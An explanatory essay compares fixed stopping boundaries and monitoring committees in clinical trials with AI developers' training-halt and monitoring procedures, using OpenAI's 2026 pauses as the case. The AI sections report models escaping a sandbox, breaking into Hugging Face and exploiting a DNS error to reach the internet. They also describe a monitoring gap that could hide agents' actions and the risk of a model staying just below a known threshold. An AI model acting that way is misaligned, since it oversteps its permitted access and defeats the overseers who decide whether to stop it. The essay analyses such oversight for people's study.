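# Fixed stopping rules and discretionary halts for AI systems, compared with clinical trial monitoring

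## What a stopping decision consists of in a clinical trial and in AI development

A stopping rule is a criterion, written before the evidence arrives, for when an activity must stop. A discretionary halt is a stop that people decide on by weighing the evidence at the time, without a binding criterion. Clinical trials have combined the two for about half a century. Statisticians set in advance how strong the results must be to end a trial early, and an independent committee considers those results along with everything else it knows.

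AI developers now face a similar decision. Some of their systems can break into computers, and in 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models more than once. In an August post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That promise leaves the decision to halt almost entirely to the company's discretion, because it specifies no quantity to measure and no level at which to act.

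Whichever method people use, a stopping decision has the same parts, in this order:

1. a measurement, the raw record of what is happening;
2. the evidence that somebody makes from it, such as a comparison between two groups of patients;
3. a trigger, the signal or finding that causes somebody to order a stop;
4. a person or body with the authority to give the order;
5. the act of stopping, meaning the mechanism that carries the order out;
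6. the conditions for restarting.

A fixed stopping rule specifies little beyond the result that should trigger a stop. Someone still has to take the measurement and someone has to act on the result, so an organisation with a precise written threshold can fail to stop because nobody was measuring. A discretionary halt also requires people to measure and act, but whoever has the authority to stop decides which results justify it.

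### An ordinary drug trial

A company might test whether its new drug prevents heart attacks by enrolling several thousand older patients at fifty hospitals. Half of them, chosen at random, take the drug, and the other half take a placebo, an inert pill that looks the same. The company is the sponsor, which means it takes responsibility for the trial. The doctors at the hospitals are the investigators, who hand out the pills and record heart attacks, deaths and side effects. Those records are the measurement. A separate panel of specialists, who do not know which patients took the drug, may check whether each reported heart attack meets the trial's definition.

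A single patient's record rarely shows whether the drug caused an injury. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance for sponsors, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), explains why. Some injuries, such as the severe skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome, are distinctive enough for one case to point to the drug. But many heart attacks in older people would have happened anyway, so only a comparison of rates between the two groups can show the drug's effect. An independent statistician makes this comparison at intervals during the trial, and each comparison is called an interim analysis.

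The statistician presents it to the data monitoring committee (DMC), which some trials call a data and safety monitoring board. Its members are mostly clinicians, with at least one biostatistician. The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints them, but they should have no other role in the trial and no continuing financial tie to the sponsor beyond their fee.

The criteria for stopping a clinical trial are partly written down before the first interim analysis. The data monitoring committee (DMC) works under a written charter, and a statistical monitoring plan gives the criteria for ending the trial early. The plan usually includes a stopping boundary, the value a test statistic must cross to meet the plan's criterion for stopping. An interim analysis can look for harm, for a benefit so clear that no more data are needed to establish it, or for futility, where the trial is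 so unlikely to succeed that continuing would expose patients to risk for no purpose. The FDA expects less proof of harm than of benefit before a trial ends early.

The data monitoring committee may also request unplanned analyses and call extra meetings without telling the sponsor, according to the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), which publishes recommendations on how to run trials. An ordinary trial therefore has both a written trigger for stopping and a discretionary one.

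The DMC has extensive access, but it only makes recommendations, and the sponsor decides. If the two disagree, CTTI advises them to try to resolve the disagreement first. If they can't, the sponsor makes the final decision and sends it, with its reasons and the committee's written recommendation, to the regulator and to the institutional review boards, the ethics bodies that oversee the trial at the hospitals. The regulator and the boards may then act on their own reading of the dispute.

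After most reviews, the DMC recommends continuing the trial as designed. It may instead advise the sponsor to end the trial, to change it (for example, by dropping a dose or excluding patients at special risk), or to suspend enrolment or treatment "until an identified uncertainty is resolved", as the FDA puts it. To recommend a suspension, the committee therefore has to identify the uncertainty, and the trial resumes once it is resolved. The sponsor carries out a decision to stop through the investigators, who stop enrolling patients or giving the drug. After a stop for safety, the sponsor must inform the FDA promptly, and if it learns of an imminent danger to patients, it should make the necessary changes as fast as it can.

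### Who sees the comparison

Blinding means keeping certain people from knowing who received which treatment, or how the treatment groups compare so far. In a double-blind trial, the participants, investigators and sponsor usually do not know either, but the DMC normally sees the full comparison while the trial is running, with the treatments identified or easy to work out. The FDA says the DMC is often the only group with access to accumulating unblinded data on both safety and efficacy.

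| Who | Part in the trial | View of the results while the trial runs | Say in stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Take the drug or the placebo | Usually do not know their own treatment | None over the trial as a whole |
| Investigators | Treat patients and record events | Their own patients' outcomes, usually without the treatment | Carry out the stop |
| Sponsor | Takes responsibility for the trial | Pooled figures such as enrolment and dropouts | Decides |
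| Independent statistician | Prepares the interim analyses | Results by treatment group | None; not a member of the DMC |
| DMC | Weighs benefit against harm | Results by treatment group | Recommends |
| Review boards | Oversee the ethics of the trial at its sites | Generally pooled figures only | May act independently |
| Regulator | Receives safety reports and reviews the protocol | Normally no interim comparison; may request the DMC's records afterwards | May act independently |

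The restriction applies even when the treatments cannot be disguised and every doctor knows which one each patient is getting. Usually, only the DMC and the statistician still see the results summarized across all the hospitals. The FDA counts results as unblinded even if the groups are labelled only "group A" and "group B". A separate team that reviews serious side effects may learn which treatment the affected patients took, but it should not see the data on effectiveness.

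There are two reasons to keep the interim comparison from the sponsor and the people running the trial. First, people who know which way a trial is leaning may run it or analyse it differently, even unintentionally. Second, outside news, such as the result of a rival's trial, sometimes gives the sponsor good grounds to change its own trial partway through, and a sponsor that has not seen the comparison can do so without being suspected of trying to rescue a failing drug. The DMC needs to see data on both benefits and side effects, because whether a rise in side effects is tolerable may depend on whether the drug is saving lives.

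### Where the committees came from and what the law requires

Some trials had monitoring committees from the early 1960s. An advisory group of the National Institutes of Health introduced the concept of a formal committee in 1967, in what became known as the Greenberg Report. According to the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the group reasoned that somebody had to watch the accumulating data to keep participants safe, but that people closely involved in a trial may not be fully objective about it.

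The Coronary Drug Project was a large American heart trial that began in the 1960s. According to the textbook section *Emergence of Group Sequential Designs in the 70s and 80s*, its investigators received the interim results by treatment group for the first two years. The trial then set up what was perhaps the first external monitoring committee, and from then on only the committee's members reviewed those results. The committee made recommendations to a separate Policy Board, which decided whether to act on them.

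*Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, a history of the work at the US heart institute, reports that the Greenberg Report's call for periodic review also prompted research on the statistics of repeated looks at trial data. The theory of group sequential designs, the basis for most modern stopping boundaries, dates only from 1969. In this line of work, people were already using judgement on interim data before they had a boundary to guide them.

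Drug companies began using DMCs later, mostly from the 1990s. US regulations require a DMC only for emergency research in which patients cannot give informed consent, although public funders such as the National Institutes of Health have required them in some of the trials they pay for. Regulators' other statements on DMCs are guidance, in which "should" means that something is recommended but not required.

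The 2006 guidance is still in force. Much of the description above comes from the February 2024 revision, which remains a draft. On the draft's page, the FDA says that it is neither final nor in effect, and that it will replace the 2006 text once final. As of 20 October, no final version appeared in the FDA drug centre's 2026 list, *Newly Added Guidance Documents*. The two texts differ somewhat in scope. In 2006 the FDA did not recommend a DMC for most clinical studies. In the draft, it notes that the committees have since spread to smaller trials, rare diseases and early-phase work.

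### One AI training run

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In many of these tasks the model runs code and uses software tools, so it can do damage long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new arrangement in enough detail to examine each part.

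Small detectors provide the measurement by inspecting the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. When a detector picks up something worrying, other AI models gather the evidence by reviewing the tools the model used, its available reasoning and its full sequence of actions. The trigger is a finding that the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, which sets off a highest-priority alert. The safety, security and research teams on call have the authority to pause the activity, and OpenAI expects them to do so unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

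This default favors stopping more than a trial's does. A DMC recommends ending a trial early for benefit only when the data are compelling, and it wants some proof even when the concern is harm. OpenAI's staff are supposed to stop when they are merely unsure. The difference is defensible because a paused run can resume the same day, whereas ending a trial too soon may leave its question permanently unanswered.

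On 20 September a model in training exploited an error in the configuration of DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI later halted training of its most capable models generally. The August procedure covers only the activity that set off the alert, so the wider halt appears to have been a discretionary decision that went beyond the rule.

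OpenAI has a system called the Control Room that can cut off a research job's further outputs within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each job having its own working shutdown. These details come from OpenAI, as reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that by then the company had set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company resumed on the condition that there would be no internet access during frontier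 training until it was satisfied with its safeguards. Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would make restarting depend less on judgement and more on meeting a requirement, though the company called its guidelines initial and was still working on a framework.

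Unlike in the drug trial, one company, OpenAI, is sponsor, investigator and statistician, and no rule keeps the people who want the run to succeed from seeing how it is going. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, with possible review by an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the August procedure gives nobody outside the company a say in whether a run stops.

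### Obeying a stop order and influencing whether it comes

A system can obey every stop order and still affect whether anyone gives one. The Control Room deals with obedience. Once someone gives the order, the outputs stop, whatever the model would have done next. The Control Room does not address the earlier measurement and evidence that determine whether anyone gives the order.

The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness of this kind in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even a perfect off switch would have gone unused if no one had seen the actions that called for it. The finding is not evidence that any agent exploited the weakness. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability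 affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Monitoring can also miss things when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest and left out some runs in which models used tools. Business Today reports that when OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew how the incident had unfolded, so the result is better evidence that the earlier monitoring fell short than that the new system would catch something unfamiliar.

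Clinical trials have always concentrated on protecting the process that leads to a stopping order, because a drug cannot refuse to be withdrawn. They do this through blinding, an outside statistician and limits on committee members' financial interests. They have never had to deal with a treatment that could deliberately influence the results.

Fixed rules and committees are open to that influence in different ways. A fixed rule does not account for dangers nobody foresaw when it was written, and a developer or possibly a model that knows the threshold can try to stay just below it. A committee can respond to unforeseen dangers, but its members depend on the information they receive, and other people can sway them. In OpenAI's procedure, the people on call have half an hour, and much of what they must judge is a record of the model's own reasoning and actions.

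## How fixed statistical boundaries work in trials

Each time a statistician tests the accumulating results of a trial, a useless drug has another chance to look effective. Trials usually call a result statistically significant if a drug with no effect would produce a difference that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. If the statistician tests the data only once, at the end, the risk of a false positive (finding an effect that does not exist) is therefore 5%. If the statistician applies the same 5% threshold in five equally spaced tests, including the final one, and the trial stops at the first significant result, the risk rises to 14.2%. It is 19.3% with ten tests and 37.3% with a hundred.

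Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the method for calculating these risks in 1969, and Proschan, Lan and Wittes tabulate the results in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* (2006). The risk of a false positive is only 53% after a thousand looks, but a false positive would be certain if the looks went on forever.

Five separate experiments, each tested at 5%, would give at least one false positive 22.6% of the time. Five looks at one trial carry less risk because each analysis includes all the patients from the earlier ones. But the risk approaches 22.6% if the trial has many times more data at each look than at the one before, because the early patients then barely affect the later analyses.

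Using a stricter test at each look offsets the risk added by repeated looks. In 1974 Klim McPherson showed that testing at a significance level of 1.07% on each of ten looks brings the overall risk of a false positive back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He also wanted protocols to state the number and timing of the looks in advance. The stopping boundaries that trials use today grew out of this idea, and they differ mainly in how strict they are at early looks compared with late ones.

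### Three boundaries for five looks

The test statistic is usually a z-score, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how much such a difference varies by chance. If the drug does nothing, there is a 5% chance that the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose that 1,000 patients enter a trial in five batches of 200, and that each batch has its own z-score. For a useless drug, these are five independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, write the z-score for all the data after k batches as

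Z(k) = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

The division by √k is there because the chance variation in a running total grows with the square root of the number of batches.

Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundary uses the same critical value at every look. To find it, a statistician can start with a guess, say 2.2, and calculate how often a useless drug would cross it at the first look. Trials that don't cross continue to the second look with another batch of data, and some cross then. The statistician repeats this through the fifth look and adds up the crossings to get the overall risk of a false positive. If the total exceeds 5%, the guess was too low. For five looks the right value is 2.41, so the ordinary p-value must fall below 0.0158 at each look, including the last.

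O'Brien and Fleming (1979) instead kept the critical value constant for the running total. For five looks, the same kind of calculation gives a constant of 4.56. Dividing it by √k at the kth look gives critical z-scores of 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Stopping at the first look requires a p-value below about 0.000005, so only an extreme result would end the trial there. By the last look the threshold is 0.041, close to the usual 0.05.

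The simplest boundary is Haybittle-Peto, which stops a trial early only if the z-score reaches about 3 and uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96 at the final analysis. J. L. Haybittle proposed it in a radiology journal in 1971, and Richard Peto and colleagues later suggested a similar rule. It lets the overall risk of a false positive rise slightly above 5%. For a trial with five looks, Proschan and colleagues correct this by requiring a p-value below 0.001 at each of the first four and below 0.046 at the last.

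A trial can apply a fixed boundary loosely. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)* (Al-Shahi Salman, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) describes a British trial of aspirin and similar drugs in people who had survived a brain haemorrhage. The trial's committee works on the principle that a difference of at least three standard errors in a major outcome may be needed to justify stopping. The protocol sets no schedule of interim looks at the data, on the grounds that their exact number hardly matters with so strict a criterion. That is reasonable for a modest number of looks, but the risk of a false positive builds up if there are many.

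### The same results under each boundary

The table applies all three boundaries to one invented trial. The drug does well at first, but its advantage then shrinks, as often happens with promising early results.

| Look | Patients so far | New batch's z-score | Running total | z-score, all data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
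| 2 | 400 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.47 | 2.41 (stops here) | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 600 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 2.83 | 2.41 | 2.63 (stops here) | 3.00 |
| 4 | 800 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 2.90 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 2.73 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 (significant) |

All three boundaries lead to the conclusion that the drug works, Pocock's after 400 patients, O'Brien-Fleming's after 600 and Haybittle-Peto's only at the end. If the drug does work, the slower boundaries have kept several hundred more patients in a trial where half receive a placebo.

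If the first two batches were unchanged but the remaining three scored −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4, the final z-score would be 0.89, far from significant. Under Pocock's boundary, the trial would have stopped before the last three batches and declared a benefit. Under the other two boundaries, it would run to the end and find no significant benefit. Pocock's boundary has the same overall 5% risk of a false positive as O'Brien-Fleming's, but more of its false positives come early, when there are few data to contradict them.

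Pocock's boundary also sets a stricter threshold at the final analysis. A trial that finishes with a p-value of 0.03 fails under it but would succeed under either of the others. According to Zhang, in *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, a trial that would otherwise need 1,000 patients must plan for 1,210 under Pocock's boundary, but only 1,030 under O'Brien-Fleming's, to keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect with five looks. If the drug works as well as hoped, though, the Pocock trial stops after 680 patients on average and the O'Brien-Fleming trial after 750. Zhang notes that trials have nevertheless tended to use the more conservative O'Brien-Fleming design. Most drugs fail to show a significant benefit, so sponsors using Pocock's boundary would usually pay for a larger trial without getting the early stop. The first patients in a trial may also be unrepresentative of the rest,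 which is a reason to be cautious about stopping early.

The Haybittle-Peto boundary has an awkward drop in its threshold at the last look. A trial could reach a z-score of 2.8 at the fourth look, which is not enough to stop, and then score −1 on its fifth and final batch. The combined score falls to 2.06, but the trial now counts as a success, even though the newest data weakened the evidence. This cannot happen with O'Brien-Fleming, because the running total of batch scores must reach the same level at every look and a bad batch only lowers it.

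### Spending the error budget

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 patients, exposed a practical difficulty with these boundaries. Its monitoring board planned seven looks at the data under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. At the sixth look, the test statistic was 2.82, above the critical value of 2.23, and after considerable discussion the board ended the trial almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the board had met on calendar dates, while the boundary assumed an equal number of deaths between looks. DeMets and Lan recall that people also asked what would have happened to the boundary if the board had called an extra meeting.

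Lan and DeMets answered this in 1983 with the alpha spending function. Alpha is the overall false positive risk, here 5%, and the function says how much of it the trial may have used by any given point. Progress is measured by the information fraction t, which in a trial that counts deaths is the number so far divided by the number expected by the end. The version that imitates O'Brien-Fleming is

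α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t), with z = 1.96

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The formula comes from imagining that the statistician checks the data continuously. If the drug is useless, the running total moves up and down at random, so once it has touched a given level, it is equally likely to be above or below that level at any later time. The probability that it has touched the level by time t is therefore twice the probability that it is above the level at time t, which is why the formula contains a 2. Setting the level at 1.96 makes this probability exactly 5% when t = 1.

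Halfway through the trial, 1.96/√0.5 is 2.77, and the formula gives about 0.0056, only a ninth of the total false-positive probability allowed (α = 0.05). Lan and DeMets also proposed a function that imitates Pocock's boundary, α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), which uses up α much faster.

| Information collected | Risk used, O'Brien-Fleming type | Risk used, Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00001 | 0.015 |
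| 40% | 0.0019 | 0.026 |
| 50% | 0.0056 | 0.031 |
| 60% | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| 80% | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 0.050 | 0.050 |

When the committee meets, the statistician works out t, reads off the permitted total, and sets that day's critical value so that the probability of crossing at this look or any earlier one equals the total. If the first look comes at the halfway point, the critical value is 2.77. (Published values can differ with the convention. Proschan and colleagues apply the function to benefit alone with a budget of 2.5%, and their halfway value is 2.96.)

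Investigators have to choose the spending function in advance, but not the number or dates of the looks. They also need a reasonable estimate of the total information. If they expect 100 deaths and 150 occur, the error budget will run out before the trial ends, so some trials spend it by calendar time instead. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guideline for writing trial protocols, asks that protocols explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, including who will see the results and who makes the final decision to stop.

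### Choosing the looks after seeing the data

A committee that can choose when to meet could abuse that freedom by calling an extra meeting when the results approach the boundary, in the hope that they will cross it by chance. The boundary is calculated on the assumption that the meeting dates do not depend on the results.

In 1989 Lan and DeMets tested a mild form of adjusting the schedule of looks in response to the data. They doubled the number of remaining looks whenever the z-score came within 20% of the boundary, and the false positive rate barely changed. In 1992 Proschan, Follmann and Waclawiw tested something closer to deliberate cheating. They fixed the first and last of three looks, then had a computer find the timing of the second that gave the best chance of a significant result, given the data so far. According to the textbook by Proschan and colleagues, even this raised the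 false positive rate by no more than about a tenth, roughly from 5% to 5.5%.

DeMets and Lan give a less reassuring account of the same 1992 study. They report that the rate could double in the worst case, but that with commonly used spending functions, even deliberately timed looks did no more harm than could reasonably occur by accident. The two accounts are compatible if the doubling requires an unusual spending function. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the protection holds for continuous functions that don't rise sharply just after a look.

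An extra look gains so little because the rule allows almost no extra error for it. In one of the textbook's examples, the critical value at 60% of the information is 2.68. If the committee looks again almost immediately, at 60.01%, the value is 2.71, so a trial that has just missed the boundary needs a slightly better result than before. By contrast, with five unadjusted tests at 5%, the worst timing raises the risk of a false positive to 22.6%. A rule can evidently leave people a good deal of freedom and still be hard to game if it limits the total error.

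But in the 1992 study, the cheat could choose only when to look. Someone who could also change the main outcome, or switch to a faster spending function after seeing the data, would cheat much more effectively. DeMets and Lan do require a trial to state its primary question clearly in advance, but their reason is that the decision to stop early depends on that question.

### Stopping because success is unlikely

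A trial may also stop for futility. The usual tool is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. For a two-sided 5% test it is

CP = 1 − Φ( (1.96 − B − θ(1 − t)) / √(1 − t) )

Here B is the current z-score multiplied by √t, and it measures the trial's progress towards its final z-score. θ is the expected final z-score if the assumed effect is real.

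Proschan and colleagues work through a trial of two diets. The planners hoped for a 2 mm difference in blood pressure, which would give an expected final score of 3.24. With 75.7% of the information collected, the difference is only 0.68 mm and B is 0.54. If the remaining patients respond as the planners hoped, the final score should be about 0.54 + 3.24 × 0.243, or 1.33, and the chance of reaching 1.96 is 10%. If they respond like the patients so far, the chance falls to 0.6%.

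Conditional power depends heavily on how much of the trial is left. In *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility*, Ellenberg and Shaw describe a hypothetical trial designed to show that a new drug raises survival from 25% to 50%, in which the new drug is doing slightly worse than the old one. If the drug's true effect is as large as hoped, conditional power is 63% a quarter of the way through the trial, 17% halfway through, and below 1% at two thirds. Committees commonly consider stopping when conditional power falls below a threshold between 10% and 20%.

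Stopping for futility cannot create a false positive, but it can end the trial of a drug that would have succeeded. If a trial has a 10% chance of missing a real effect without futility stopping, a rule that stops it whenever conditional power under the hoped-for effect falls below 10% raises that chance to at most 0.10/(1 − 0.10), or 11.1%, even with continuous monitoring.

That calculation assumes the interim data are accurate. LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial, stopped for futility with conditional power of about 10%, yet its final analysis showed a significant benefit. Ellenberg and Shaw explain that the interim analysis relied on the investigators' judgements of whether each patient's cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used a central committee's judgements and some further follow-up. The two sets of judgements differed enough to change the result, a measurement problem that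 refining the boundary would not have fixed.

### When the committee may overrule the boundary

Suppose a trial allows a 2.5% risk of falsely declaring a benefit. Some trials of useless drugs start badly, then have a lucky run and cross the efficacy boundary late. A futility stop ends those trials before the lucky run, which brings the false positive risk below 2.5%. The designer can then lower the efficacy boundary slightly, bringing the risk back up to 2.5% and making it easier for a good drug to succeed.

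A futility boundary is binding when the designer has lowered the efficacy boundary on the assumption that any trial crossing the futility boundary will stop. If the committee overrules the futility boundary and continues the trial, an ineffective treatment could later cross the lowered efficacy boundary by chance, which raises the risk of a false positive above 2.5%.

With a non-binding futility boundary, the designer calculates the efficacy boundary as though there were no futility stop. The committee can then ignore the futility boundary without raising the false positive risk, but the test for benefit is slightly stricter. Proschan and colleagues strongly prefer non-binding boundaries because, in their experience, committees treat futility boundaries as advice, and when a trial never crosses one, nobody can know whether the committee would have followed it.

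Committees sometimes continue a trial after it crosses an efficacy boundary, for instance because another outcome looks bad. This makes false positives rarer, as DeMets and Lan point out, because the trial has already met the standard for a positive result and requiring more evidence can only take that result away. But the trial may lose a true finding, and its patients may keep receiving the worse treatment in the meantime. To reduce the loss of true findings, Lan and colleagues proposed reclaiming the error spent on the ignored crossing and making it available at later looks.

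### What carries over to AI evaluation

Fixed statistical boundaries guard mainly against declaring success too early. The corresponding mistake for an AI developer is to decide too early that a system is safe, and then release it or resume training. The strict boundary should therefore apply to a finding of safety. If a developer applied an O'Brien-Fleming boundary to a finding of danger instead, the evidence of danger at the first look would have to reach 4.56 standard errors before the developer had to stop.

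Trials can require less evidence to establish harm than to establish benefit. After the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two heart-rhythm drugs harmed patients, its second phase tested a third. The investigators set separate boundaries for that phase, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive for harm but only 2.5% for benefit. OpenAI's August procedure also favors caution by making a pause the default.

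The point about overruling also applies to AI testing. A safety team that distrusts a passing result and orders more tests does not raise the risk of clearing a dangerous system, as long as the system must still pass. But a manager who sets aside a failed test can raise that risk if the plan relied on the failure being final. A developer who keeps testing a model until it passes makes a false pass more likely, just as taking five looks at trial data makes a false positive more likely.

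The numerical boundaries are harder to transfer to AI systems, because a spending function depends on how far along the trial is, and monitoring of a released model may have no planned end. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) handles open-ended tests by spending alpha according to a geometric series. A developer could, for example, allow 2.5% at the first look, 1.25% at the second and half the previous amount at each look after that, and the total would never exceed 5%. But very little alpha would remain for later looks, so clearing a system would become steadily harder.

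A more serious difficulty is that AI evaluations usually have no control group. A trial assigns patients to the drug or a placebo at random, so if the drug does nothing, the expected difference between the groups is zero. The statistician does not need to know in advance how many heart attacks to expect, because the placebo group supplies that figure. An evaluation typically gives one model a set of tasks and compares its score with a threshold. Evaluators can calculate how much the score would vary if the test were repeated, and even set a stopping boundary for it. But they cannot learn from this whether the threshold marks the start of real danger, or how much the model adds to what people can do without it. To measure what the model adds, a developer could randomly assign volunteers to work with or without it, much as in a trial.

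The boundaries also require each look to add new data about the same thing. SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistical program, warns that its methods are inappropriate when successive increments of data are not independent, and that people may distrust a very early stop based on few responses. A death counts the same in the first month of a trial as in the thirtieth, but an AI model in development changes between evaluations, and its tasks and tools may change too, so a pass last month cannot simply be added to a pass today. Repeated attempts at a few similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of patients.

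Running an older model alongside the new one on a frozen set of tasks would show whether the new model is more capable under the same conditions, but not whether either model is safe.

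## How a monitoring committee reaches its decision

A stopping boundary usually covers only a trial's main outcome. The data monitoring committee also has to weigh side effects, mistakes in the data, news from other trials and unforeseen problems. It does this in a fixed sequence of steps, most of which control who sees which information. The members largely decide for themselves how to weigh the evidence.

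### From charter to minutes

Before there are any results, either the sponsor or the committee drafts a charter, and the other agrees to it. In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends that every member accept the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets the meeting schedule, the quorum, who may attend each part of a meeting, which data the members will see and what they may recommend. It should also bar the committee from redesigning the trial after seeing unblinded results.

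A charter can still leave the main decision almost completely open. RECOVERY was a very large trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. In *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, committee members Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022) report that their charter contained no hard stopping rules and left them to judge whether the evidence on deaths was strong enough "to affect national and global treatment strategies". The members assumed that they would not recommend stopping early for benefit unless the fall in deaths was at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors, a threshold strict enough to allow 20 looks at the data.

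A meeting usually starts with an open session, which the sponsor, the investigators and sometimes the FDA may attend. They discuss recruitment, dropouts, late data and other matters that don't reveal how the treatments compare. The sponsor can also present results from other trials. In RECOVERY, the investigators told the committee in this session how many severe cases they expected and what they planned to do next.

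Everyone then leaves except the members and the statistician who presents the comparison. In the RECOVERY trial, the closed report on each treatment was a few pages long, with 28-day survival curves and a table of the treatment's effects on every planned outcome. Two statisticians programmed the analyses separately and compared their results before each meeting. The members also saw the interim results combined with those of other relevant trials.

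If something looks odd, the committee can request unplanned analyses, for example to check whether a difference holds under other assumptions.

The committee gives the sponsor its recommendation in writing, and preferably in conversation as well. If the committee recommends no change, one sentence saying so is enough. If it recommends a change, the FDA advises the committee to share only the data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision, because if the sponsor rejects the recommendation, the trial will continue with some of its results already disclosed to the sponsor.

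The committee keeps separate minutes for the open and closed sessions. The closed minutes stay with the committee, or with the group that prepares its reports, until the trial ends. The FDA may then ask for them and for the data behind each interim analysis. It recommends that sponsors archive those data.

These steps leave the hard questions open. Sandercock and colleagues list several that kept returning, such as how long to go on testing a treatment that looks slightly harmful when many people believe it works, and when to run an unplanned futility analysis. The first four RECOVERY treatments were competing for the same patients during a short first wave of the epidemic, so making a negative result for one drug more convincing took patients who could have helped to test another.

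### Boundaries as guidelines

Trial protocols often describe their boundaries as guidelines. *Multi-centre, randomised, open-label, blinded endpoint assessed, trial of corticosteroids plus intravenous immunoglobulin* (Eleftheriou, Collaco Moraes and colleagues, 2023) sets out the protocol for KD-CAAP, a trial of steroids in children with Kawasaki disease, which can damage the arteries of the heart. The committee should consider stopping early only if the p-value for benefit on one of the two main outcomes falls below 0.001, and it must also consider the other outcomes, safety and clinical criteria. Under the protocol, "reasons will be recorded for disregarding a stopping guideline." There is no guideline for stopping for futility, because even a disappointing result would be useful in later analyses that combine several trials.

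The THRIVE trial, which tests whether blood-thinning drugs prevent clots after treatment for varicose veins, gives its monitoring committee still more freedom. *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment* (Machin, Whittley and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for one formal interim analysis, when half the data on the main outcome are complete. The stopping boundaries are non-binding, so the committee need not recommend stopping when a result crosses one, and the trial's steering committee may reject a recommendation to stop.

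The committee may also stop THRIVE for safety at any time if it thinks an excess of events in the treated groups is causing avoidable harm. Under the protocol, this decision "would not be based on any statistical criterion." The committee can therefore act on a few severe bleeds without waiting for a statistically significant difference. But if it failed to act, critics would have no written standard for showing that it should have.

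Treating a stopping boundary as a guideline suits trials because the boundary is calculated for one outcome and assumes the data are sound. A drug might cross the boundary for preventing heart attacks while strokes are rising, or a hospital might be late in reporting its deaths. A binding boundary would need a clause for every such case. The drawback of flexibility is that neither patients nor sponsors can know in advance what the committee will do when a result crosses the boundary.

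### Why harm usually needs less proof

The FDA's lower standard of proof for harm has an ethical basis. Participants accept some risk to find out whether a treatment helps. Once it seems likely to hurt them, it is hard to justify asking them to take more risk just to confirm the harm. Benefit requires stronger proof because a false finding could expose many future patients to a useless drug and end the trial that would have corrected the mistake.

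There are exceptions. If a drug also appears to improve the main outcome, the FDA accepts that the committee may need a more precise estimate of the harm to weigh it against the benefit. The threshold for reporting a possible serious risk to the FDA may be lower than the threshold for stopping the trial, and a trial can sometimes continue after such a report.

A committee may need stronger evidence of harm before stopping a trial if doctors already prescribe the drug outside it. Stopping on weak evidence would protect the trial's participants but might not persuade those doctors to change their practice. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial faced this problem.

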